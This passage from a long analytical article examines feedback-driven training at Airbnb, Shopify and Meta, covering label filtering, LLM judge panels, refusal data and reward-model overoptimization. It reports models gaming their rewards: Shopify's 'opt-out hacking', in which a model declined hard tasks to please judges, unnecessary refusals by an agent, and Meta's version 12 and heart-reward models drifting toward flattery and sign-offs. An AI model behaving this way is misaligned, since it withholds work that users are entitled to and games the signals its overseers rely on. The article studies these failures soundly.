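| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
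| Clear preferences, adopted replies only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone gave the largest helpfulness gain in the main study, but the model cited worse sources. Restricting the data to adopted replies raised citation overlap above the baseline but eliminated two-thirds of that helpfulness gain.

A worker can prefer one of two replies even if neither is fit to send, but adopts a reply only if willing to send it to a customer. Suppose a customer asks the bicycle shop for a refund. One suggested reply is friendly and promises the money, while the other is curt and quotes the wrong policy. A worker might prefer the friendly one and send neither. Training on this preference pair would teach the generator to be friendly and to promise refunds, but the adoption filter would remove the pair.

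It's hard to say which of the two trained models was better for customers. The helpfulness score depends partly on a model that learned from people's preferences, so some of the 0.048 loss could reflect style that workers liked but customers didn't need. The filter also left fewer pairs to train on, which alone could explain a smaller gain in helpfulness, though not the better citations. If this experiment used the same split, it had only about 500 test cases, and Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, so the 0.014 change in citation overlap could be partly chance. The baseline scores are also higher here than in the main comparison, which the paper doesn't explain, so the figures in the two tables aren't comparable.

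Research on other products makes the conflict more believable. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In their model of user preferences, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones had 0.273. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to reward citations almost regardless of whether they support the claim.

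Experts seem to be more careful. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. The judges slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider range of sources. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, experts also marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

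Both studies are correlational, so they can't prove that citations caused the votes. Still, a single preference label seems to carry little information about sources, and Hou and colleagues recommend giving annotators explicit criteria for judging citations. Airbnb similarly collects a separate label for the relevance of the documents.

### Filtering labels and keeping old ones

Before training, an LLM judge screened the live labels for low-quality examples and for contradictions between a label and the worker's reply. It removed 14.3% of the examples for the retriever and ranker and 34.5% of those for the generator. Training on the filtered examples instead of all of them raised recall@75 from 0.670 to 0.708 and citation overlap from 0.112 to 0.131. Precision, helpfulness and correctness hardly changed.

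Without the filter, live labels gave recall, precision and citation overlap of 0.670, 0.394 and 0.112, exactly the same as offline labels in the main comparison. This may be a coincidence or a mistake in one of the tables. If all the figures are right, live labels were no better than offline labels on these three measures until the judge had filtered them. Much of the improvement that the paper attributes to labeling during the work would then be due to the filter.

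Zhao and colleagues also tested whether to retrain on new labels alone or on a mixture of new and old. The mixture improved precision@8 by 8% on old cases and by 4% on recent ones. The gain on old cases is expected, since a model trained only on new data tends to forget what it learned before. The gain on recent cases is more informative because it means the old labels still helped with current work. The generator trained on equal parts old and new data, and the ranker did best with one part old to two parts new.

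These ratios may not suit a company whose policies change often. Such a company needs to date its labels, like the corrected examples in the bicycle shop's prompts, so that it can remove those that predate a policy change.

### What the agreement score measures

Zhao and colleagues argue that live labels are also of higher quality, based on what they call agreement. They use the term to mean that a worker's label is consistent with the reply the worker sent, rather than in its usual sense that two annotators gave the same label. For example, a label is inconsistent if the worker marks the cancellation policy as irrelevant but then uses it to advise the customer. A human expert and an LLM each looked for such conflicts, and the score averages their verdicts.

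| Label | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Adoption | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Relevance | 0.436 | 0.923 |

Part of the increase is probably inherent in live labeling, because people who have just written a reply know which documents they used, while an offline annotator has to guess from a log. That is a real advantage, but consistent labels can still be wrong. A worker who misunderstands the refund policy, sends the wrong answer and marks the wrong document as relevant would get a perfect consistency score. Finding that error would require a second worker to label the same case independently.

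A test of timing on about 2,000 cases used the same score. Some workers labeled while handling the case and others after it had ended. The delay made almost no difference for three of the labels. For missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% with immediate labeling and 63.9% with delayed labeling, perhaps because people forget what they had to look up. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest recording missing knowledge immediately if the customer can wait, and leaving the other labels until after the reply. This would make the method usable in live chat, where workers don't have six minutes to spare.

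The measured effect of the delay depends on who was checking. The human reviewers' score fell by 6.5 points with the delay, and the LLM's fell by 18.5. Zhao and colleagues average the two scores, citing a correlation above 0.90 as justification. The eight pairs of average scores in the paper do give a correlation of 0.90, but this shows only that the human reviewers and the LLM found the same kinds of label easy or hard. They could still disagree about many individual cases.

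The timing test also casts doubt on the first row of the table. Immediate preference labels scored about 67% in that test, much closer to the offline 0.635 than to the live 0.832. Adoption and relevance scores were similar in both tests.

### Smaller and larger models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on four other models.

| Model | Helpfulness before and after | Citation overlap before and after |
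|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.373 → 0.636 | 0.057 → 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.379 → 0.606 | 0.097 → 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.672 → 0.683 | 0.104 → 0.104 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.632 → 0.644 | 0.105 → 0.122 |

The small models gained far more in helpfulness. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored about as high on helpfulness as the 70-billion-parameter model had before training, but its citation overlap was only a little over half as high. A company that looked only at helpfulness might switch to the small model to save money and get replies that seem helpful but are based on the wrong documents.

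The one 70-billion-parameter model in the paper's results improved slightly on both measures, but the paper calls the effect on helpfulness at that size "mixed", perhaps because other versions did worse. A gain of 0.012 is small enough that a company with a strong model might reasonably doubt whether the labels are worth the workers' time. Results at one size also don't reliably predict results at another. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), plain fine-tuning beat the preference methods at 3 billion parameters and came last at 7 billion.

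### Edits as labels

Airbnb has also tried collecting labels without extra clicks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes case notes during a conversation. Workers correct the notes as they go, and each correction yields a preference pair in which the edited note is preferred to the original. Some edits reflect only personal taste, so an LLM and human reviewers checked the pairs, and only those with a clear improvement were used for training.

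On 1,200 cases, an LLM judge's overall score rose only slightly, from 0.879 to 0.885, mostly because the notes left out less. A classifier that dropped trivial notes raised it slightly more, from 0.880 to 0.888, and shortened the summaries by about a quarter.

Handling time fell by 3% at the pilot sites relative to other sites. Airbnb couldn't run an A/B test because workers' experience varied and scheduling was too complicated, so it compared how each group's handling times changed after the launch. The other sites had a summary only at the end of each conversation, so the 3% measures the value of getting notes during the conversation. It doesn't show how much the workers' edits contributed.

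Workers can edit or label only the cases that reach them. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) cites analysts' figures that Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of support issues without a person in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before. As that share grows, workers will see fewer cases, and probably harder ones. Models trained on their labels would then learn less about routine questions, including any that the AI answers wrongly without the customer noticing. To keep those questions in the training data, Airbnb would have to send workers a random sample of them to label.

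## Shopify Sidekick: teaching a model to refuse what its logs never showed

Airbnb's workers can't label cases that never reach them, and Shopify, whose software runs online stores, found a similar gap in the data behind Sidekick, its AI assistant for merchants. Sidekick has a planner that interprets a merchant's request and passes each task to a specialized model. The customer segmentation model translates plain-English requests, such as one for customers who spent at least $500 last month, into Shopify's own query language, which most merchants can't write. The merchant can then send those customers a discount.

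Shopify fine-tuned an open model for this job on tens of thousands of real queries, all of them successful. The model handled common requests well. But Shopify doesn't store customers' occupations, and when a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the model still wrote a query. The query returned nobody, and the merchant would conclude that none of the store's customers were doctors.

### Why successful logs can't teach refusal

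Shopify's earlier post *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* shows how a model can write a valid query for almost anything. When asked for customers with the status "enabled", the model searched for that word in customer tags, which are labels that merchants add, instead of checking the account status. A search for the tag "doctor" would also run without error, but in most stores it would find nothing.

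The training data had survivorship bias because the selection process removed the failures. A request entered the data only if the model had written a query for it and the query had passed evaluation. The examples therefore trained the model to write queries but never to decline. More logs would have had the same gap, and so would a test set drawn from them, which probably explains why the problem didn't show up in Shopify's training metrics.

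General-purpose models have the same weakness. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three prompts to test 16 models on 1,800 database questions with a built-in flaw, such as a reference to data the database doesn't hold, and on the 1,800 valid originals.

| What the prompt said about the question | Flaws noticed | Valid questions that got a query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 99% |
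| It may contain errors | 67% | 90% |
| It contains a flaw | 93% | 52% |

Without a warning, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49% of the flaws. The strongest warning was false for the valid questions, but many models treated those questions as flawed anyway. A prompt that only makes a model more suspicious will therefore also make it refuse valid requests. To do better, the model has to learn which requests are impossible.

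### The failed merge

Shopify worked with Toloka, a data-labeling company, to produce about 600 standard examples and 602 refusals. It then fine-tuned the model on these examples combined with the logs, but reports only limited improvement.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the merged data, even if "tens of thousands" of logs means only 20,000. The two sources also contradicted each other on some requests, which had a query in the logs and a refusal in Toloka's data. Either the annotators were wrong about these requests or the original evaluation had passed queries it should have failed. In the second case, the model was learning from the logs to answer some impossible requests.

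Fine-tuning can't resolve such a conflict. Suppose the training data pairs nearly identical requests with a query nine times and with a refusal once. The training loss is lowest when the model gives the refusal a probability of 10%, so the model will usually write the query.

### Four judges and four categories

Shopify then used four LLM judges to relabel the logs. Each judge's prompt included examples from Toloka's data with their human labels, so that the judge would follow the annotators' decisions rather than guess what data Shopify stores. About 1,200 human labels could then guide decisions on tens of thousands of requests.

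The judges sorted problem requests into four categories. The examples here are illustrative.

| Category | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable with more context | Customers who bought the product in my last email | The planner looks up the product first |
| Missing capability | Customers who are doctors | The model declines |
| Wrong skill | What were last week's sales? | The planner sends the request to the analytics model |
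| Ambiguous | My best customers | Sidekick asks whether "best" means spending or number of orders |

Shopify required the categories to be mutually exclusive. If a request could fit two of them, careful judges might choose differently, and Shopify would learn little about the request from their disagreement. The order of the steps also helped. The pipeline first separated out ambiguous requests, then turned unsolvable requests into refusal examples. For solvable requests, it checked the original query and kept or replaced it.

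A new label counted only if all four judges gave the same verdict for consistent reasons. Shopify writes that a person should decide the disputed cases, but the process it describes drops them.

Each judge agreed with Toloka's labels nearly 90% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75. However, the judges' examples came from the same set of labels, and Shopify doesn't mention holding any back for this test. The judges may do worse on new kinds of request, and they would also repeat any consistent mistake in the human labels.

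### How much the judges helped

| Comparison | Score before | Score with curated data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, trained without refusals | 0.619 | 0.798 | 0.179 |
| Simple merge | 0.762 | 0.798 | 0.036 |

The first row gives the 28.9% improvement that Shopify reports, but the original model had no refusals in its training data, so almost any refusal data would have helped it. The second row is a fairer test of the judges, because both versions started from the same model and differed in how Shopify prepared the data. Curation reduced failures by about 15%, from 23.8% to 20.2% of the test, which is a useful gain, but Shopify doesn't give the size of the test. If each version answered a separate set of requests, each set would need about 1,000 requests to clearly distinguish a 3.6-point gap from chance. Fewer would be enough if both versions answered the same requests.

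In a manual check, refusal accuracy was 86.3% and the false positive rate was 4.6%. Shopify doesn't define these terms, but they presumably mean that the model declined 86.3% of impossible requests and 4.6% of possible ones. As with hallucination flags, the share of refusals that are mistakes depends on how common impossible requests are. About half of refusals would be mistakes if 5% of requests were impossible, and about 18% if 20% were. Shopify doesn't report how common impossible requests are, so the 4.6% could be a minor problem or a serious one.

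Shopify had already seen a model refuse too much. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes a model that, during reinforcement learning against LLM judges, learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. Shopify calls this "opt-out hacking" and had to update its judges and syntax checks to stop it. Toloka's account of the partnership lists unnecessary refusals as one of two main causes of poor results in segmentation and analytics. In one case, the agent broke down transactions by both location and payment type, then declined to extend the breakdown and asked the merchant to choose one of the two. Toloka gives no dates, so it's unclear whether the refusal training contributed to these refusals.

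Refusal examples can be made without annotators. In *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026), Tian, Shen and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto deleted a field from the database description shown to the model, so the correct response to any question that needs the field is to decline. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters correctly declined none of these questions at first, 42% after fine-tuning and 93% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on standard queries rose from 14% to 62% and then 91%, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. However, the test questions came from the same process as the training questions, and real merchants will ask for missing data that the deletions didn't cover.

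### Four judges with a shared blind spot

The case for requiring unanimity is older than LLMs. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011) works out the error rates for panels of classifiers that look for wrong labels. Suppose each of four judges has a probability p of wrongly calling for a label to change. If their errors are independent, all four make the mistake with probability p⁴, which is 0.0001 when p is 0.1. If they all err on the same examples, the probability stays at 0.1, so adding the other three judges doesn't reduce it.

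Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each of four judges labels 1,000 requests "answer" or "refuse" and is right on 90% of them. In the first panel below, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, all four are wrong about the same 50 requests, perhaps because they all lack information about a field that Shopify added recently. Their other errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
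|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 90% |
| Unanimous and right | 656 | 765 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 0.1 | 50 |
| Disputed and dropped | 344 | 185 |
| Share of accepted labels that are wrong | 0.015% | 6.1% |

The second panel's accepted labels are wrong about 400 times as often as the first's, though it would look better because it agrees more often and drops fewer examples. A fifth judge with the same blind spot would raise the error rate slightly, to 6.5%, because it would dispute some of the correct labels and none of the 50 wrong ones. Those 50 labels are also wrong in the same way. If they mark refusal as the correct response to requests that use the new field, the model will learn to refuse those requests consistently.

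Experiments suggest that LLM judges are much closer to the second panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

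n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Four judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.8. People themselves disagreed about many of the pairs, so a panel may do better on clearer questions. But the correlation was still substantial on the pairs that at least 80% of people labeled the same way.

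Choosing judges from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. Shopify doesn't name its four judges, but four of the best available models would probably share many mistakes.

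Shopify also requires the judges' reasons to agree, which could catch some of these mistakes, since judges may reach the same wrong verdict for different reasons. It wouldn't help if all four wrongly judged that a field doesn't exist, because they would also give the same reason. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested a more active check. They sampled eight answers per question from a single model, and on one set of medical exam questions 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. They then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Wrong answers changed 14.0 to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3 to 5.5% for right ones. The check helps identify suspicious answers, but it left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

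### The cases that unanimity removes

Even a panel with independent errors drops about a third of the examples in the calculation above, and in practice these won't be a random third. Suppose a merchant who has tagged some customers "doctor" asks Sidekick for customers who are doctors. A judge who considers the tags will call the request solvable, but one who overlooks them will call it a missing capability. The panel drops the request, so the model never learns to check the tags before it declines. The unanimity rule therefore leaves out requests that are hard to classify, much as the original logs left out impossible ones. Brodley and Friedl warn of a similar danger with rare exceptions, which can look like labeling errors.

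All four judges could also easily miss the same ambiguity, treat a difficult request as easy, and approve a query that answers the wrong question. When Lin and colleagues tested models with the milder warning, the models detected 92% of questions that contradicted the database's structure but only 24% of ambiguous ones.

Shopify could check for this by having people review a small random sample of the unanimous labels. If 6.1% of them are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 96% chance of including at least one error. The disputed requests also need human labels, but for training, because they contain the distinctions the model hasn't learned.

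### Later loops at Shopify

Shopify calls the segmentation system a flywheel because the judges next label requests from the improved model's traffic. But Shopify published results for only one round, all from offline tests. These results don't show whether a second round helped, or whether wrong refusals became more common as the model trained on more of the judges' labels.

The closest thing to evidence over several rounds of training comes from another part of Sidekick, which builds automated workflows for merchants. The fine-tuned model matched the existing system on offline tests, but when Shopify gave it 1% of real traffic, merchants activated its workflows 35% less often. The tests had left out common requests, such as edits to existing workflows. Shopify added examples of the failures it found, retrained the model and closed the gap in two weeks. It now retrains the model weekly,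 mainly on conversations in which the merchant activated the workflow. A correct refusal produces no workflow to activate, so this filter could again leave the model with too few examples of refusals.

Shopify describes a later design for Sidekick that looks for failures every day. A judge picks out poor conversations, and several models suggest repairs. The system replays each conversation with the suggested repair, and if the judge still scores it low, Toloka's annotators correct it. Shopify also recommends testing judges on randomly sampled traffic, because annotators would otherwise never see a conversation in which the judge wrongly accepted an empty customer list.

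## Meta's chat characters: fifteen rounds of reward modeling

Meta lets people make up characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These chats have no right answer to check, whereas Shopify can check whether a query finds the right customers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight afterwards. Airbnb and Shopify each published results for only one round.

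Meta trained the model to increase engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who engaged. If 20 people send 400 messages, depth is 20. If ten more people start using a new version and send two messages each, depth drops to 14 even though nobody is chatting less. Breadth would go up, so Meta needs both measures.

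### From a conversation to a new version

Each round has seven steps:

1. **Sampling.** Filters remove private and unsafe content from users' conversations, and a program drops near-duplicates. No character can supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. **Annotation.** Trained annotators read these conversations or chat with a character themselves, then choose the more engaging of two replies. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some bad replies.
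3. **Reward modeling.** The choices train two preference models with 70 billion parameters. The pointwise model scores one reply at a time and uses the same loss as the bicycle shop's reward model. The pairwise model reads both replies together and predicts the annotator's choice. Smaller classifiers predict how users will behave.
4. **Rejection sampling.** A model writes several replies to each message, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold.
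5. **Fine-tuning.** Meta trains Llama 3.1 70B on the selected replies and other data, then uses DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style.
6. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes new replies to saved conversations, with the pointwise model's score as the reward.
7. **Testing.** After offline checks, a seven-day A/B test compares the new version with the current one, usually on 10% of traffic each.

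Reinforcement learning works best on messages that the model handles badly. To find them, Meta favored messages on which the reward model's scores for different replies varied widely. It didn't look for low average scores because a reward model's scores are comparable only between replies to the same message. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, and choosing by average score would have included four times too many role-play and romance conversations.

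Meta also tested whether the saved conversations need to be recent. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is good evidence for repeating the loop, because the models differed only in the age of their prompts.

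### Why annotators' preferences were the main reward

Meta has far more users than annotators, but Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering. Users also normally react to a single reply, while annotators compare pairs of replies that Meta can control. For example, Meta discards pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model can't simply learn to favor long or cheerful replies.

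Annotators often disagreed too. In one experiment, three annotators labeled each pair. Training raised the pointwise model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when scored against one randomly chosen label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. Training only on unanimous pairs did no better, at 70.9%. A team with a limited budget could therefore collect one label per training pair and save repeated labels for its test set.

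Meta built classifiers for five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up, which agreed well with the preference model in a small study. It uses them only as extra scores when ranking replies for rejection sampling, because Nie and colleagues found four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

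- Users often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifier favors wordy answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The paper links this to the flattery problem in ChatGPT.
- Some kinds of conversation get a much higher share of positive reactions, so the classifier can predict reactions from the topic without learning which reply is better.
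- A user who enjoyed earlier replies may give a thumbs-up to a poor one.

In rejection sampling, the classifiers can only help choose among replies that existing models have written, whereas reinforcement learning would keep changing the model to raise the scores the classifiers give.

### What the eight public versions achieved

In the table, the win rate is the share of messages for which a reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the previous version's. One reward model learned from users' conversations and the other from internal conversations, in which contractors and staff talked to the characters. Bold marks engagement changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

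| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | **+1.7%** | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | **+2.1%** | **+3.8%** | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | **+4.5%** | **+18.2%** | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1% | **−2.9%** | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | **+2.1%** | **+19.4%** | 58.8% | 57.3% |
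| 14 (February) | **+8.8%** | **+11.2%** | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% | **+5.0%** | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In the paper's appendix, six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, version 8 raised only depth, and version 12 raised only breadth. The paper's summary puts the number that raised both at seven. Four versions clearly raised both.

If all these changes lasted and multiplied, breadth would have grown by 21% and depth by 74%. But each test lasted only a week, so a gain that wore off within a month would still count in full. Meta doesn't report results for users kept on version 7, which would have shown the lasting difference. Some gains also came from new features. Letting users request pictures added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, about as much as the version's whole gain, and pictures that characters sent unprompted were the main source of version 10's gain. The larger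 gains came later, in versions 11, 13 and 14. Meta's flywheel therefore kept producing improvements, but there is no sign that each round made the next more productive.

The loop worked well for some problems. Characters sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English, and a reward model had learned to favor English replies. After Meta added preference pairs and training examples to correct this, the failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions, as measured by an LLM judge, also fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

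The model got worse at other tasks. Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while version 7 scored 50.5. Scores also fell from 86.0 to 66.6 on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and from 46.7 to 39.3 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. By version 14, the MATH score had partly recovered, to 58.7, but the MBPP score had fallen further, to 55.8. Few people ask a role-play character to write code, so Meta may consider the drop in coding ability acceptable.

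### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Its A/B test showed almost no change in breadth and a 2.9% drop in depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model toward replies that the user-traffic reward model scored too highly. The paper also cites version 12 as a reason not to use user-signal classifiers in reinforcement learning, which suggests that Meta had used them that way for this version.

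The warning came from the reward model for internal conversations. The pairwise preference model for user traffic did not detect the problem and favored version 12 on 66.8% of messages. It works differently from the pointwise model but was trained on similar data, so the two probably made many of the same errors, much as LLM judges from different companies do.

Meta then set a ceiling of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. The table supports watching the gap more than it supports the ceiling. Versions 11 and 14 were both above 65% on user traffic and did very well. Version 14 came after Meta adopted the ceiling, although according to the paper, later versions stayed below it. Across the eight versions, the correlation between the user-traffic win rate and the change in depth is only about 0.1. Version 12's gap of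 27 points was more than twice as large as any other. One failure isn't enough to set a precise threshold, but a win rate above 65% could still be a useful reason to investigate.

The paper also describes a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which Meta corrected by changing its annotation guidelines and training data. The appendix doesn't show this spike. The share of replies with emojis was 20.2% in version 10, 15.9% in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12, all lower than the 27.8% in version 1.

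In a separate experiment that gives clearer evidence about emojis, Meta removed them from the text before the reward model scored it, so the reward model couldn't favor them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the model imitating the style of earlier turns in a conversation. In a flywheel, the previous version of the model wrote many of those turns, so a bad habit can pass to the next version and grow even if no annotator approved of it. Meta now removes repeated phrases and broken formatting from its training prompts as well as its fine-tuning data, which reduced repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

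### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization by having a large "gold" reward model take the place of human judges. Its choices trained smaller reward models, and the researchers then trained a language model against those. Because the gold model could score any output cheaply, they could track real quality, as the gold model defined it, throughout training. For reinforcement learning, they found that

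R = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. A larger α means that quality improves faster at first. A larger β means that the reward model's errors catch up sooner. Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole improvement is gone at d = e^(α/β). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example:

| d | KL | Improvement in real quality |
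|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising through the last row of the table, so a team that saw only that score would pick that row.

When a system instead keeps the highest-scoring of n replies, the formula is R = d(α − βd), with KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 16 replies gives a KL of only 1.8. But Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare selection with reinforcement learning, because selection also overoptimizes at a lower KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model.

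Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimization. A KL penalty didn't improve quality at any given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what should happen if a team collects fresh labels and trains a new reward model in each of k rounds. If each round covers a distance of d/k, it adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

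R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With the same α and β, covering a distance of 12 in one round gives an improvement of only 0.07, while covering it in four rounds of 3 gives a total of 6.7. This calculation optimistically assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated judge. Overoptimization decreased from round to round but didn't disappear, and the gains flattened after the third. Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting from the base model each time worked best. Models that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had overoptimized. Meta also pools its labels and starts each version from Llama 3.1, which may be why version 13 did so well right after version 12 failed.

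More labels allow more training against a reward model, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √log M by only 12%. Their theory assumes that the pairs don't depend on the quality of the answers. A flywheel collects comparisons of outputs that earlier rounds have improved, so it could do better than the theory predicts.

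Version 12 looks like a model past the peak of the curve, but annotators' mistakes could have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues point out that their simulated judge is right by definition, whereas real labels may not match what people want. The reward model may have mispredicted the annotators' choices, or predicted them well while the annotators misjudged what users would enjoy. Meta could have distinguished these explanations by asking annotators to compare versions 11 and 12, but the paper reports human comparisons only up to version 7.

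In those earlier comparisons, annotators preferred the new version 51.3% of the time on average, while the reward model scored it higher 56.3% of the time. Disagreement among annotators could fully explain this gap, which would otherwise suggest overoptimization. If annotators agree with the reward model on 60% of pairs, about as often as in Meta's single-label test, they should prefer the new version 0.6 × 56.3 + 0.4 × 43.7 = 51.3% of the time. The same calculation gives 54.1% for version 12. About 1,200 human comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish 54.1% from an even split.

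### How quickly a reward model ages

Meta tested four reward models on four batches of labels. Each model had been trained on all the labels up to its date. The table gives the share of annotators' choices in existing conversations that each model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | September labels | October labels | November labels | December labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
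| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was much less accurate on October's labels than on its own, but it got no worse after that. Each batch seems to have had features that the earlier ones lacked, perhaps because a new version had written the replies or users were asking for different things. Slow drift in people's tastes would have produced a steadier decline. In conversations that annotators held themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50% and 51.3% on later ones, hardly better than guessing.

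During reinforcement learning, a reward model has to score replies unlike those it trained on, so its accuracy on the next month's labels (56% to 62%) is probably a better guide to its usefulness there than its accuracy on its latest batch (about 72%). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same mismatch by retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. The method gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current language model is still likely to write, and it clearly improved results on summaries and chat.

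Adding new labels didn't make Meta's reward models worse on the old ones. The December model did slightly better on September's labels than the September model had. Nie and colleagues credit this to annotation guidelines that changed very little. If people's preferences change, old labels can become misleading. Relabeling some old pairs would show whether this has happened, as with the bicycle shop's January sentences. *Controllable AI* (2026) cites research in which giving older preferences exponentially less weight worked better than standard DPO.

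### Training on "love" reactions

Another group at Meta did use a user signal directly in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, where users can tap a heart on a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Users whose share of hearts among first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. People who already like an assistant may both tap hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that better replies caused either.

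Han and colleagues trained a classifier with 8 billion parameters on a million replies to predict hearts. Across ten earlier models that hadn't been trained on this signal, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts.

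| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

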